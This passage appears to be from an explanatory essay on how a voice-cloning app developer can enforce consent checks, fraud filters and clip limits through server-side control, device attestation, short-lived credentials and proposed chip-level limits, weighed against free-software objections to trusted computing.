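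Recording doesn't defeat the script filter, the count or the consent check, because they take effect before there is any audio to record. But a user could take a few clips made with the speaker's consent and use them as the voice sample for another program with no rules. The developer should therefore focus on deciding whether to make a clip, and expect little control over it afterwards.

### What to leave on the device

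The developer's server should keep the counts, the important keys and the final decisions wherever possible.

| Rule | What the server does | What the device can do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clips a day | Keeps the count and makes the audio | Shows how many clips are left |
| No fraud scripts | Makes the final check | Warns the user before sending a script |
| Consent | Checks the signed record and whether it is still valid | Records the speaker and asks for confirmation |

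This arrangement requires users to send their scripts and voice samples to the developer, which some won't want to do. The developer could run its servers in enclaves to protect that data. It could also do most of the computation on the phone and keep an essential part of the voice model on the server, although the user could try to train a replacement for that part.

Attestation should be one signal among several. Google advises developers not to rely on Play Integrity alone, and suggests a range of responses instead of simply allowing or blocking a request. A phone with a strong result might get the full 20 clips, one with a basic result might get five in the user's own voice, and one that makes hundreds of requests an hour might have to solve a CAPTCHA. Google and Apple advise developers to assess the effect on their users before blocking anyone. A check may fail because the phone is old,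 the device is new or the service is down. Play Integrity also limits an app to 10,000 requests a day across all its users unless the developer asks for more.

Permissions should also expire quickly. After checking the device, the server can issue a credential that lasts an hour and works only with a key in the phone's secure hardware. If the developer later blocks the device, its access ends within the hour. A credential valid for a year would give a thief far more time to use it, and the device could go the whole year without another check.

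Some rules can still run entirely on the device if an occasional failure does little harm. An offline version could include a weaker voice model that speaks only in a few stock voices, with a local limit on the number of clips. Someone who removes the limit gets more clips of a voice that belongs to no particular person. Cloning a stranger's voice is poorly suited to offline use because a single failure can hurt someone who never agreed to the risk.

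Future chips might enforce limits themselves. Ansari describes a proposal to place small security circuits across an AI chip, each of which would reduce a usage allowance as the chip worked. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100. Nobody has shown a working version, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for widespread use. Ansari also argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, since it can't prevent all of it. Inspectors could check a data centre for signs of tampering, but they won't check every user's laptop.

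### The objection that the hardware works against its owner

The campaign group Defective by Design objects that Intel's SGX locked people out of part of their own computers. It accepts separate security hardware if the user controls it, but says Intel's version served film companies instead. The free-software activist Richard Stallman called an earlier generation of this technology "treacherous computing", and the cryptographer Ross Anderson warned that whoever ran it would gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

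0ddc0de and colleagues point out that closed TEEs limit outside researchers to observing inputs and outputs and studying the program files. Attackers with enough time find flaws anyway, while owners can't easily check the code that guards their fingerprints. Attestation can also exclude people who choose a different operating system. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's guidelines for digital identity wallets call for Google's strong result on Android 13 or later. According to the guidelines, key attestation could support systems without Google's services, so the developer doesn't have to rely on Google alone to decide which phones are acceptable.

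Some critics have proposed an "owner override", which would let someone at the machine make it report that it was running whatever software they chose. That would give the owner back control, but the voice-cloning developer could no longer rely on any report, because a user could switch off the filter and have the machine report that it was still running.

One reply to the objection is that nobody has to install the voice-cloning tool. That is reasonable for an optional app, but much less so if banks, employers and governments all demand an approved device. A better reply is that the tool also affects people other than the owner. Owning a laptop doesn't give anyone a right to clone a stranger's voice, and the stranger had no say in which software the owner installed.

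This reply supports the consent check and the fraud filter more than it supports the 20-clip limit. If the limit exists mainly to sell a more expensive subscription, it protects the developer's income, much as disc encryption protects a film company's. The developer can avoid most of the conflict by counting clips on a server, because it can then limit its own service without locking the owner out of any part of their machine.
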